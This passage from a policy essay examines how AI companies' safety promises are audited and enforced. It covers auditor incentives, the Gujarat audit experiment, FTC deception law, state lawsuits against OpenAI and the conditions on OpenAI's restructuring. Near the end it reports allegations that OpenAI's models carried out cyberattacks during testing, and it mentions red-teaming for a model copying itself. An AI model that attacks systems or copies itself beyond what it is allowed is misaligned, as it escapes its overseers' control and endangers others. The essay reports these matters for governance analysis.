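Speed is a harder problem because a level 2 audit takes months, and a company may release several models in that time. If every release had to wait for a full audit, careful companies could fall behind rivals that skipped it. Auditors can avoid some of the delay by regularly reviewing things that change slowly, such as who approves a release, and checking only what is new about each model. The competitive problem remains as long as audits are voluntary, but Illinois will reduce it by requiring all large frontier developers to be audited from 2028.

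Auditors also have to keep up with the volume of material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that such a small team would spend most of its time reading what the company produces and still leave some of it unreviewed. He is probably right if the aim is to audit everything Anthropic does. Six people could still check a few well-defined promises thoroughly, provided they choose the promises themselves and list what they didn't have time to examine.

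## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

An AI company usually picks its auditor, pays it, agrees the scope of the audit and decides what to publish. It can use any of these powers to get a better report than it deserves. A company can therefore receive a clean report from a competent auditor while breaking its safety promises, even if nobody lied.

Suppose a company's monitoring has a serious weakness that each of three honest audit firms has a 30% chance of missing. Hiring one firm gives the company a 30% chance of a clean report. Hiring all three and publishing only the most favorable result raises that chance to 66%, assuming the firms' mistakes are unrelated. The company could raise the chance further by asking each firm what it plans to examine and hiring the one that leaves out the monitoring. Outsiders would struggle to notice either tactic. Brundage and colleagues report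 that outside assessments of AI companies are generally done under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that sometimes even the evaluator's name is kept secret.

The fee can also influence auditors who would never falsify anything, because a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to read ambiguous evidence generously. Working for free doesn't fully solve this, because auditors also need access. METR's investigators at OpenAI took no payment but still worried about discouraging future invitations.

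### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they hire and pay. The scheme had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. The regulator certified auditors, renewed their certificates every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

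Everyone involved still thought the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that would typically have cost about $800 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. They randomly placed about half the plants under new rules:

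1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

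Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. When the colleges re-measured, 59% of readings were over the limit. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new rules, that share fell to roughly 5%.

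Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. So the improvement doesn't seem to come from better firms joining the reformed scheme.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Capping a few extremely high readings in the comparison group reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking that those readings were genuine.

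The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the reformed plants got all of them together. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the bonuses began, which is some evidence that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor will still cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the work, and a well-paid one can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks the readings.

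### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old audit system shows that certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion may not produce honest reports when companies choose and pay their auditors. Illinois's audit law has a similar weakness, because developers hire their own auditors each year, and an auditor who reports problems may not be rehired.

Copying the Gujarat reforms would be harder in AI. The regulator had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, while only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer. Drawing an auditor at random from a list of three would stop a company from choosing its favourite, but the same auditor would soon return to the same company. Random assignment might also send a biosecurity specialist to examine cyber defences, so each subject would need its own list.

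Re-checking is easier for pollution too. A second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare the two readings. A second AI auditor could check whether a company monitored 60 particular model runs. But two competent auditors might disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, and it would be unfair to cut one auditor's pay for that. The company might also have changed the model before the second audit, so it would have to keep a copy of the audited model and the original logs.

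Finally, Gujarat's regulator punished polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected honest reports to reach an authority that would act on them. Under the White House Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own directors, so more honest audits might change companies' behaviour less than they did in Gujarat.

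### Responsible Care and the limits of certification

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles the AI companies' joint pledges. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's disaster damaged them all. Members agreed to ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel members for persistent violations but never did in the programme's first decade.

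*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. It used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted chemicals by toxicity, and adjusted for each facility's size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members.

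Some results suggest that members improved more slowly, but King and Lenox advise caution because the effect lost statistical significance when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a different method to study 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and also found worse results for members. These studies cover only emissions, and there is some evidence that members had fewer accidents.

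The association later made outside certification compulsory. From 2005, accredited auditing firms examined each member's headquarters and facilities, and members had to renew their certificates every three years, according to an early draft of a study of the change, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013).

Two studies found no statistically significant effect of third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the final version of the emissions study, compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

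One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, without requiring any particular level of emissions. A company could pass with a well-organised system but unambitious goals. Audits of AI companies may have the same problem if they cover only procedure, or only whether controls work "as intended".

Certification may still be useful. By 2002, laws already covered about 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for certification to improve. AI companies' promises overlap much less with existing law. The 2013 draft also reports that in the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001, a similar environmental standard, certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones.

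The chemical industry also has far more companies to watch, with about 1,500 in King and Lenox's sample, while six companies signed the Accord. A small group can watch its members more closely, and King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a more successful scheme in the American nuclear industry, which had few companies. The nuclear operators' own institute inspected plants and could bring in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency with the power to close them. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The Accord's signatories are few enough for a similar arrangement, but they have no equivalent agency to bring in.

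King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, as well as clear and impartial checks. For AI, this means that better auditors also need someone willing and able to act on their reports.

### How financial auditors got a supervisor

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely supervised one another through peer review. Then the energy company Enron collapsed, and the accounts that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved turned out to have hidden large debts. Andersen also sold consulting services to Enron, so a critical audit could have cost it that income as well as the audit fee.

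Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. It did not change who pays the auditor, and Congress did not adopt a proposal to make companies change auditors regularly, even though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

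The American reform is therefore a precedent for supervising auditors without ending their dependence on clients. It is also hard to tell how well the reform worked, because no randomly chosen group of public companies stayed under the old rules for comparison.

Supervising AI auditors would be harder in some ways than supervising financial auditors, because AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria comparable to detailed accounting rules. They also don't agree on how much a model can change before an earlier audit's conclusions no longer apply. But a supervisor could start by checking simpler things, such as whether an auditor chose its own samples and kept its evidence.

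### Proposals for supervising AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors, and the government would have to approve its standards. They hope a private body could keep up with the industry and that government approval would give it legitimacy. But it might recruit from the same small pool of people as the auditors and the companies, and hesitate to punish former colleagues.

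Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties. This would help a board that can't judge technical skill, and prevent a firm good at network security from presenting itself as an expert on biological weapons. But strict entry rules could shut out new auditors when there are already too few, and lax ones would accredit weak firms. They suggest that people and organisations already evaluating AI should set up the programme. That would be quick, but it would look rather like the accountants' old system of supervising themselves, so an outside supervisor should follow soon.

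The same shortage of people complicates the independence rules that Brundage and colleagues propose, because many AI experts own shares in AI companies. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would normally impose a waiting period on people moving between a developer and an auditor. If this excluded too many experts, they would let a recent employee do a narrow technical job under someone else's direction.

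Auditors in other fields often have to limit how much of their income comes from a single client, typically to 10% or 15%. A firm that audited only frontier developers would find such a limit nearly impossible to meet. If all six Accord signatories hired the same firm and it had no other work, at least one of them would provide at least a sixth (about 17%) of its income. The firm could take on clients outside frontier AI, or regulators could allow a higher limit. The firm shouldn't sell consulting to the companies it audits, because it could end up judging its own advice.

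### Who else could choose or pay

Brundage and colleagues want urgent research on ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026. That is also the deadline for the Accord's signatories to hire their auditors, so the first contracts will probably follow the old model. The main alternatives have different weaknesses:

| Arrangement | In favour | Against |
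|---|---|---|
| Managers choose, and the company pays | It is quick, needs no new law and lets the company find the right specialist | An auditor with bad news may lose the next contract |
| Independent directors choose, and the company pays | The managers under review can't dismiss the auditor | Directors may also prefer a clean report |
| A public body assigns the auditor, and the company pays a fixed fee | The company can't shop around for a lenient auditor or push down the price | The body needs legal power or every company's consent, and could assign the wrong expert |
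| All developers pay into a pool that hires the auditors | No single company controls an auditor's income | Developers could jointly press the pool to keep audits cheap |
| The government pays | The auditor needs no money from the industry | Budget cuts or politics could weaken the audits |
| An insurer pays | It loses money if it underestimates a risk it covers | It has little reason to investigate harm it doesn't cover |

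Credit ratings provide some evidence that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

A pool with assigned auditors comes closest to the Gujarat reform. Six companies could set one up by contract without waiting for Congress, although any of them could leave after a bad report. In the meantime, a company could let its independent directors choose the auditor and sign a multi-year contract that managers can't end because of an unwelcome finding. The company would still pay the auditor, but the auditor would have less reason to fear losing the job over a report.

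### Rotation, liability and publication

Regular rotation stops an auditor from growing too close to a company and gives a new team the chance to find what the last one missed. But the new team may need months to understand a developer's systems, and there may be nobody qualified to replace the old one. Gujarat's three-year limit was not enough by itself. For AI, changing the people who lead the audit, or having a second firm re-check a sample of the work each year, may work better.

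Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, because a firm that negligently approved a dangerous system might have to compensate the victims. But the damage could be far larger than anything a small nonprofit could pay, so unlimited liability might leave only large firms willing to do audits. Those firms might protect themselves by wording their reports so cautiously that they were useless. Complete immunity, however, would protect careless auditors too. A reasonable compromise would cap an auditor's liability for honest mistakes but not for fraud or for claiming to have done tests it never ran.

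Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing, but only for people who follow established best practices. They also suggest that lead auditors personally sign their findings, a practice that research on financial auditing has found to improve results.

Publishing audit reports lets outsiders challenge them and makes bad ones harder to hide. A company can reasonably object to revealing its security weaknesses, and staff may be less frank if they expect their words to be published. Announcing each audit before it starts would reveal much less. If a company had to publish the auditor's name, the subject and the expected completion date, it couldn't hire three auditors and quietly discard two reports. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker showing each company's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions, which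 could include these notices.

### Who counts as an auditor under the Accord

In November 2026, Avani Desai criticised the Accord in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) for not defining who qualifies to carry out its assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so her firm could benefit if companies needed accredited assessors. The article discloses this. Her interest is a reason to be careful about the remedies she proposes, but anyone can confirm these omissions by reading the Accord.

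Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. The Accord's wording doesn't clearly rule this out, and it doesn't cover commercial ties like the one between Anthropic and Accenture. Desai wants assessors to disclose such relationships before starting an assessment and to have someone independent review their work.

She also argues that neither of the professions likely to do this work necessarily has all the skills it requires. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to test governance, controls and evidence. This seems right. Brundage and colleagues propose that one lead auditor bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole report.

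Accreditation could help with these problems, but it should be open to small specialist groups as well as established assurance firms. Otherwise the Accord's signatories might hire auditors who have the right credentials but can't examine a frontier model.

### A checklist for judging an audit report

1. Who chose the auditor, and could the managers under review dismiss it?
2. Who paid, and was it enough? An auditor can't have done months of work across several departments for the price of a week's testing.
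3. Does the auditor sell the company anything else, own shares in it or depend on it for much of its income?
4. Which promise did the audit cover, and did the auditor judge the result or only the procedure?
5. Who picked the samples, and what did the auditor ask for but not receive?
6. Which models and dates does the conclusion cover, and what has changed since?
7. Could the company demand changes or block publication, and has it commissioned other audits that it hasn't published?
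8. Did a named person sign the report, and can anyone re-check the work and punish the auditor if it was careless or dishonest?

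## Enforcing a promise through general law

An auditor who finds that a company broke a safety promise can report it but can't impose a consequence. If no AI law makes the promise binding, someone has to bring a claim under older laws that apply to businesses in general. Those laws protect particular groups from particular wrongs, such as customers from deception and investors from false information, so a claim over a broken public promise succeeds only if the company also wronged one of those groups.

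The table outlines the main American routes. Details vary by state.

| Route | Who may sue | What they must prove | What they can win | Where it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party to the contract | A binding promise, a breach and a loss | Compensation, occasionally an order to perform | The public has no contract with the company |
| Reliance on a promise | Someone who acted on the promise | A clear promise, reasonable reliance and resulting harm | Compensation, often only for what they lost by relying on it | Few people change their plans because of a safety pledge |
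| Federal deception law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A misleading statement or omission that matters to consumers' choices | An order to stop, with penalties for disobeying it | The promise is vague, or consumers don't care about it |
| State consumer law | The state attorney general and, in many states, consumers | Much the same as the FTC | Penalties, refunds and court orders | The same problems, and consumers often need a loss of their own |
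| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or investors who bought or sold | A false statement important to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly | Penalties or compensation | The law protects many forecasts |
| Charity law | The attorney general, sometimes donors or directors | Use of charitable assets against the charity's purpose | Orders about how the charity is run, or the return of assets | Most developers were never charities |
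| Company law | Shareholders, usually on the company's behalf | Bad faith by directors, such as ignoring known warnings | Compensation, usually paid to the company | Courts rarely second-guess directors |
| Government purchasing | The agency, the Justice Department or a whistleblower | A broken contract term, or a knowingly false claim for payment | Termination, or up to three times the government's loss plus penalties | The promise isn't in the contract |

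### Contracts and reliance

The White House pledges would be hard to enforce as contracts. A contract normally requires an exchange, and the signatories got no binding promise in return. The people who use their models also weren't parties to the pledges.

A business that pays for access to a model has a contract with the developer, but the developer's safety framework usually isn't part of it. Standard terms often state that the signed document is the whole agreement, and they cap damages. Before signing, a large customer such as a bank could negotiate to include the current framework in the contract, require prompt notice of any departure from it, and reserve the right to end the contract. The developer could still change the framework on its website, but the version in the bank's contract would continue to apply.

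Courts can sometimes enforce a promise even if the person who made it received nothing in return, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. Suppose a developer promises a hospital in writing that it will keep outside monitoring on a model for two years, and the hospital builds a service on the model. If the developer drops the monitoring after three months and the hospital has to rebuild the service, the hospital may have a claim for the cost. Someone who only felt reassured by the promise has no loss that a court could compensate.

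### The FTC's test and the White House commitments

The FTC enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company made a representation, left something out or did something that conveyed a message.
2. This was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
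3. It was material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices or conduct regarding a product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. It presumes that express claims are material, although the company can try to rebut this.

Days after the first White House pledge, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023) that the FTC could enforce the pledge. Senior officials of all seven companies had publicly affirmed the commitments, and at least some companies had repeated them on their websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether the promise is in a privacy policy or a blog post. It has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes, including two that governed transfers of Europeans'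 personal data to the United States.

The firm conceded that many of the commitments were vague or about the future, but thought some were enforceable immediately, including those on testing models and reporting their limits. It also noted that the FTC judges the "net impression" a statement makes on an ordinary consumer, so careful qualifications may not protect a company.

This argument is sound but incomplete, and the precedents support it less than they appear to. A claim to comply with a data programme describes what a company does now, while much of the 2023 text describes what companies will do. Kelley Drye also admits that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have seldom tested the theory. The firm doesn't discuss whether the commitments were material to consumers, which may be the hardest part.

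### The test applied to one promise

In the 2023 text, companies promised that their red-teaming would give "significant attention" to several dangers, including a model's ability to copy itself. Meta said it tested for autonomous hacking but not specifically for self-copying. Would that omission count as deception?

The FTC could easily show that Meta had made a public statement. To show that the statement was misleading, the FTC would argue that an ordinary reader would expect a company to test for each danger on the list. Meta could reply that "significant attention" doesn't mean a separate test, and that its hacking tests covered the danger well enough. It could also argue that its model was no more powerful than the 2023 frontier and so fell outside the pledge. The net-impression rule would help the FTC against the first reply, but less against the second, because the pledge states that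 limit in its text.

The FTC would then need to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Few people choose a chatbot because its developer tests for self-replication. Surveys or proof that businesses considered the pledge before building on Meta's model might help, but the FTC could well lose on this point. A promise about children's safety or personal data would be much easier to connect to consumers' choices.

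If the FTC won, it would normally get an order against the company, typically lasting 20 years, but no fine for the first offence. Breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook, over broken privacy promises, also required outside privacy assessments every two years. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. A deception case can thus create a new duty to audit, although Facebook's assessor had judged its privacy controls effective during the period covered by those claims.

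### Why statements about the present are easier to attack

The wording of a statement largely determines what the FTC or a state would have to prove. These invented examples all concern the security of model weights:

| Statement | What would make it deceptive | The company's best defence |
|---|---|---|
| "Two employees must approve every copy of our model weights" | Access records showing that one person could copy them alone | The records are wrong, or the lapse was trivial |
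| "From January, two employees will have to approve every copy" | Evidence that the company never meant to do it, or kept repeating the promise after abandoning it | It meant to, and circumstances changed |
| "We are committed to protecting our model weights" | Very little, short of having almost no protection | It made some effort |
| "We believe our security is adequate" | Evidence that the company didn't believe it, or knew facts that undercut it | It held the opinion honestly, and experts disagree |

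An investigator can check the first statement against the records. The second is a promise, and it may have been honest when the company made it. Breaking it is some evidence that the company never intended to keep it, but companies also abandon plans because a project overruns or a manager leaves. The FTC can argue that consumers understood the promise as a guarantee, though the company will answer that they understood it as a plan.

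Courts often treat statements like the third as puffery, meaning promotional talk too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Opinions also get some protection, but a company can't use "we believe" to hide a fact. If its security team had reported the previous week that an intruder could copy the weights, omitting that report could make the opinion misleading.

The FTC's recent AI cases have mostly concerned claims about what a product was or could do. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the agency's action against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company allegedly claimed to have developed the tool using material that included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model had been trained mainly to classify academic writing. In another case, companies sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly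 targeted advertisements using people's conversations. According to the FTC, the service didn't listen to anyone, and the companies were reselling email lists.

A case over a false safety statement would fit the FTC's recent approach better than a case over a dangerous model. In 2025 the White House told the FTC to avoid legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing service whose users could have generated fake reviews, because the possibility of misuse didn't make the tool illegal.

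### The FTC's inquiry and its separate proposal

A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas.

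Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cited an unnamed source who said that each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials and privacy policies. It needs both kinds of document for a deception case because it has to compare what a company told the public with what the company did. The source added that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to third-party AI organisations later. An outside evaluator's unpublished findings could therefore become evidence.

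At the time of these reports, the FTC was still gathering evidence for its inquiry and hadn't accused either company of breaking the law. Members of the public can complain to the agency, but they can't force it to act or sue under the FTC Act themselves.

The inquiry is separate from a policy statement that the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026, which concerns AI systems' answers. DiResta explains that the FTC thinks consumers expect AI systems to aim for accuracy, so a company may deceive them if it secretly designs a system to put some other goal first. An ordinary chatbot mistake wouldn't count as deception. The proposal doesn't address whether companies follow their safety frameworks, and the FTC doesn't need the statement to pursue a false safety claim. The proposal does restate the principle that a company can't correct a misleading impression with a disclosure buried in its terms of service,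 which also applies to safety claims.

### Florida's suit and those that followed

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on a state test, close to the federal one, that covers any representation, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to the consumer's detriment".

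Most of the suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, but parts of it concern OpenAI's safety promises. Florida accuses the company of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The state cites the one-week evaluation of GPT-4o and alleges that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required far more.

Florida also describes OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of highly advanced AI, and alleges that the team got only 1% to 2%. But Florida leaves this pledge out of the deceptive statements it lists in its deception claim. The statements it lists are broader claims about safety, testing and reliability, most of them in the present tense.

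The pledge would have been harder to use. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI could argue that it has until July 2027, although it would struggle to explain why it disbanded the team. The pledge may be more useful to Florida as evidence that OpenAI's general statements about putting safety first were untrue.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, but by 14 September a federal judge had returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). If granted, the order would be a stronger outside check than any American AI law imposes,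 and the court would have to decide who gives the approval and by what standard. No ruling on the request had been reported by early December.

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which includes conduct that a company should have known was deceptive. That is far below the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53, but a single case can involve thousands of violations. In a New Mexico case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations, and at $5,000 each the penalty was $375 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The same number at Florida's maximum would cost $750 million.

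Other states have followed:

- Texas sued OpenAI and Altman under its own consumer law, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable without adequate guardrails (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). Passages quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Sued By Texas Attorney General Over Deceptive Practices* match Florida's complaint almost word for word.
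- On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they want penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, and that some also want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly took unlawfully from minors.
- California sued on 16 November under its general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports.

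None of these cases had produced a reported decision on whether OpenAI deceived anyone. In response to the October suits, OpenAI said that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving protections such as parental controls. It told Texas that safety standards should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". That is a reasonable argument for legislation, but it isn't a response to an accusation that OpenAI's own statements were false.

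### Investors and government buyers

Securities law becomes relevant when a safety claim reaches investors, for instance in an annual report or a presentation to a venture fund. The federal ban on securities fraud covers private share sales too, so it applies to developers that have never listed their shares.

Investors who sue must usually show that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The SEC doesn't have to prove such a loss. In March 2024, two investment advisers agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI.

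Promises about the future are harder to challenge. Listed companies get special legal protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. This protection doesn't cover false statements about present safeguards or forecasts made in a company's first sale of shares to the public, so the prospectus for that sale is a good place to look for safety claims. Any compensation goes to investors, not to people harmed by the model.

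A government agency can write a safety promise into a purchasing contract and end the contract if the supplier breaks it. If the supplier asks for payment while knowingly hiding the breach, it may violate the False Claims Act. A whistleblower can sue under that act on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered, which gives an employee with access to the test records a strong reason to report the breach.

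However, the hidden breach must matter to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew about it and kept paying, the company has a good defence. A pledge that isn't in the contract is unlikely to matter, so an agency that cares whether a supplier follows its own framework should make compliance a condition of payment.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise its charitable assets. This gave them power over its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted conditions, which Delaware set out in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding. The main ones on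 safety were:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.
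- The attorneys general get advance notice of significant changes to how OpenAI is governed.

These undertakings are much firmer than a pledge at a White House ceremony because OpenAI gave them to officials who could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. But they mostly specify who makes a decision and what the decision-maker may consider. The committee can halt a dangerous model but doesn't have to, and members of the public can't sue to force it to act.

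The conditions have applied since the restructuring closed in October 2025. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, didn't also sit on the company's board. That deadline has passed, so either attorney general can now ask for proof.

Shareholders have weaker tools. In Delaware, only those with at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares, or $2 million worth if it is listed, can sue over how directors balance profit against the company's public purpose. Shareholders of any Delaware company can also sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor its main risks or who knowingly ignored warnings. These cases are hard to win without internal records, but the board committees required by the White House Accord should produce such records.

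### Musk's case over OpenAI's founding promises

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, argued that its leaders had broken a promise to run it as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. He sought $150 billion, Sam Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that no binding agreement had required it to remain purely a nonprofit, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026).

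Musk lost his case against OpenAI without a court ruling on the merits of his claims. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. The time limit was three years for his claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two for his claim that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk sued in 2024 and said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury evidently thought he should have known earlier. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), the verdict form instructed jurors not to consider whether OpenAI had broken its promise if they found the claims late.

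Musk said he would appeal. As of August, according to Mondaq, he had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal immediately, but the judge hadn't granted one and he hadn't filed a notice of appeal. The appeal described in IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) is in a different case, about trade secrets. Musk's remaining claims, about competition and false advertising, were continuing alongside court-ordered mediation.

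Legal claims have time limits, so anyone who relies on a promise should act soon after learning that the company may have broken it. For people who relied on an old version of a policy, the time limit may also start when the company announces a change, so it's worth recording the date of the announcement as well as saving the text.

The trial still produced evidence that others could use. Florida's complaint, filed two weeks after the verdict, cited an OpenAI executive's diary and a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying", both of which had come out in the trial.

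### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

Like SB 53, these older laws give a company's lawyers a reason to make its promises vaguer or drop them, so broken promises could become rarer only because companies promise less. Privacy policies may have become vaguer for a similar reason. The FTC has policed them for decades, and Kelley Drye describes them as famously opaque, though companies have other reasons to write them that way.

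The best reply is that a company can't stay silent if the law requires it to publish. A large developer that deleted its framework in response to the lawsuits would break SB 53, and later the New York and Illinois laws too.

This reply has two gaps. These state laws cover catastrophic risk, so a company could still drop its 2023 promises on subjects such as bias and watermarks. A company can also cover every required subject in vague words. Preventing that would require a regulator that can reject an empty framework. The European AI Office's powers are closer to this than any that California has.

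Publishing no safety commitments also protects a company less than it might seem. The FTC and the states can challenge unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and a practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise. To prove unfairness, the FTC has to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh. Florida's suit against OpenAI alleges unfairness and negligence as well as deception, so OpenAI would still face much of it if it had never published anything about safety.

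A company can also reduce its risk without saying less, by describing what it does now and correcting the description when its practice changes. The threat of lawsuits may therefore lead companies to make fewer promises and more dated statements about current practice. Auditors could check such statements more easily, but the statements don't bind a company for the future.

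## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tests its models and what it told the public about those tests. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, no other state had sued over the cyberattacks that OpenAI's models carried out during testing. California's case is about what happened inside the company, often with unreleased models, whereas Florida's is mostly about what ChatGPT does to its users. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

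### The Hugging Face incident

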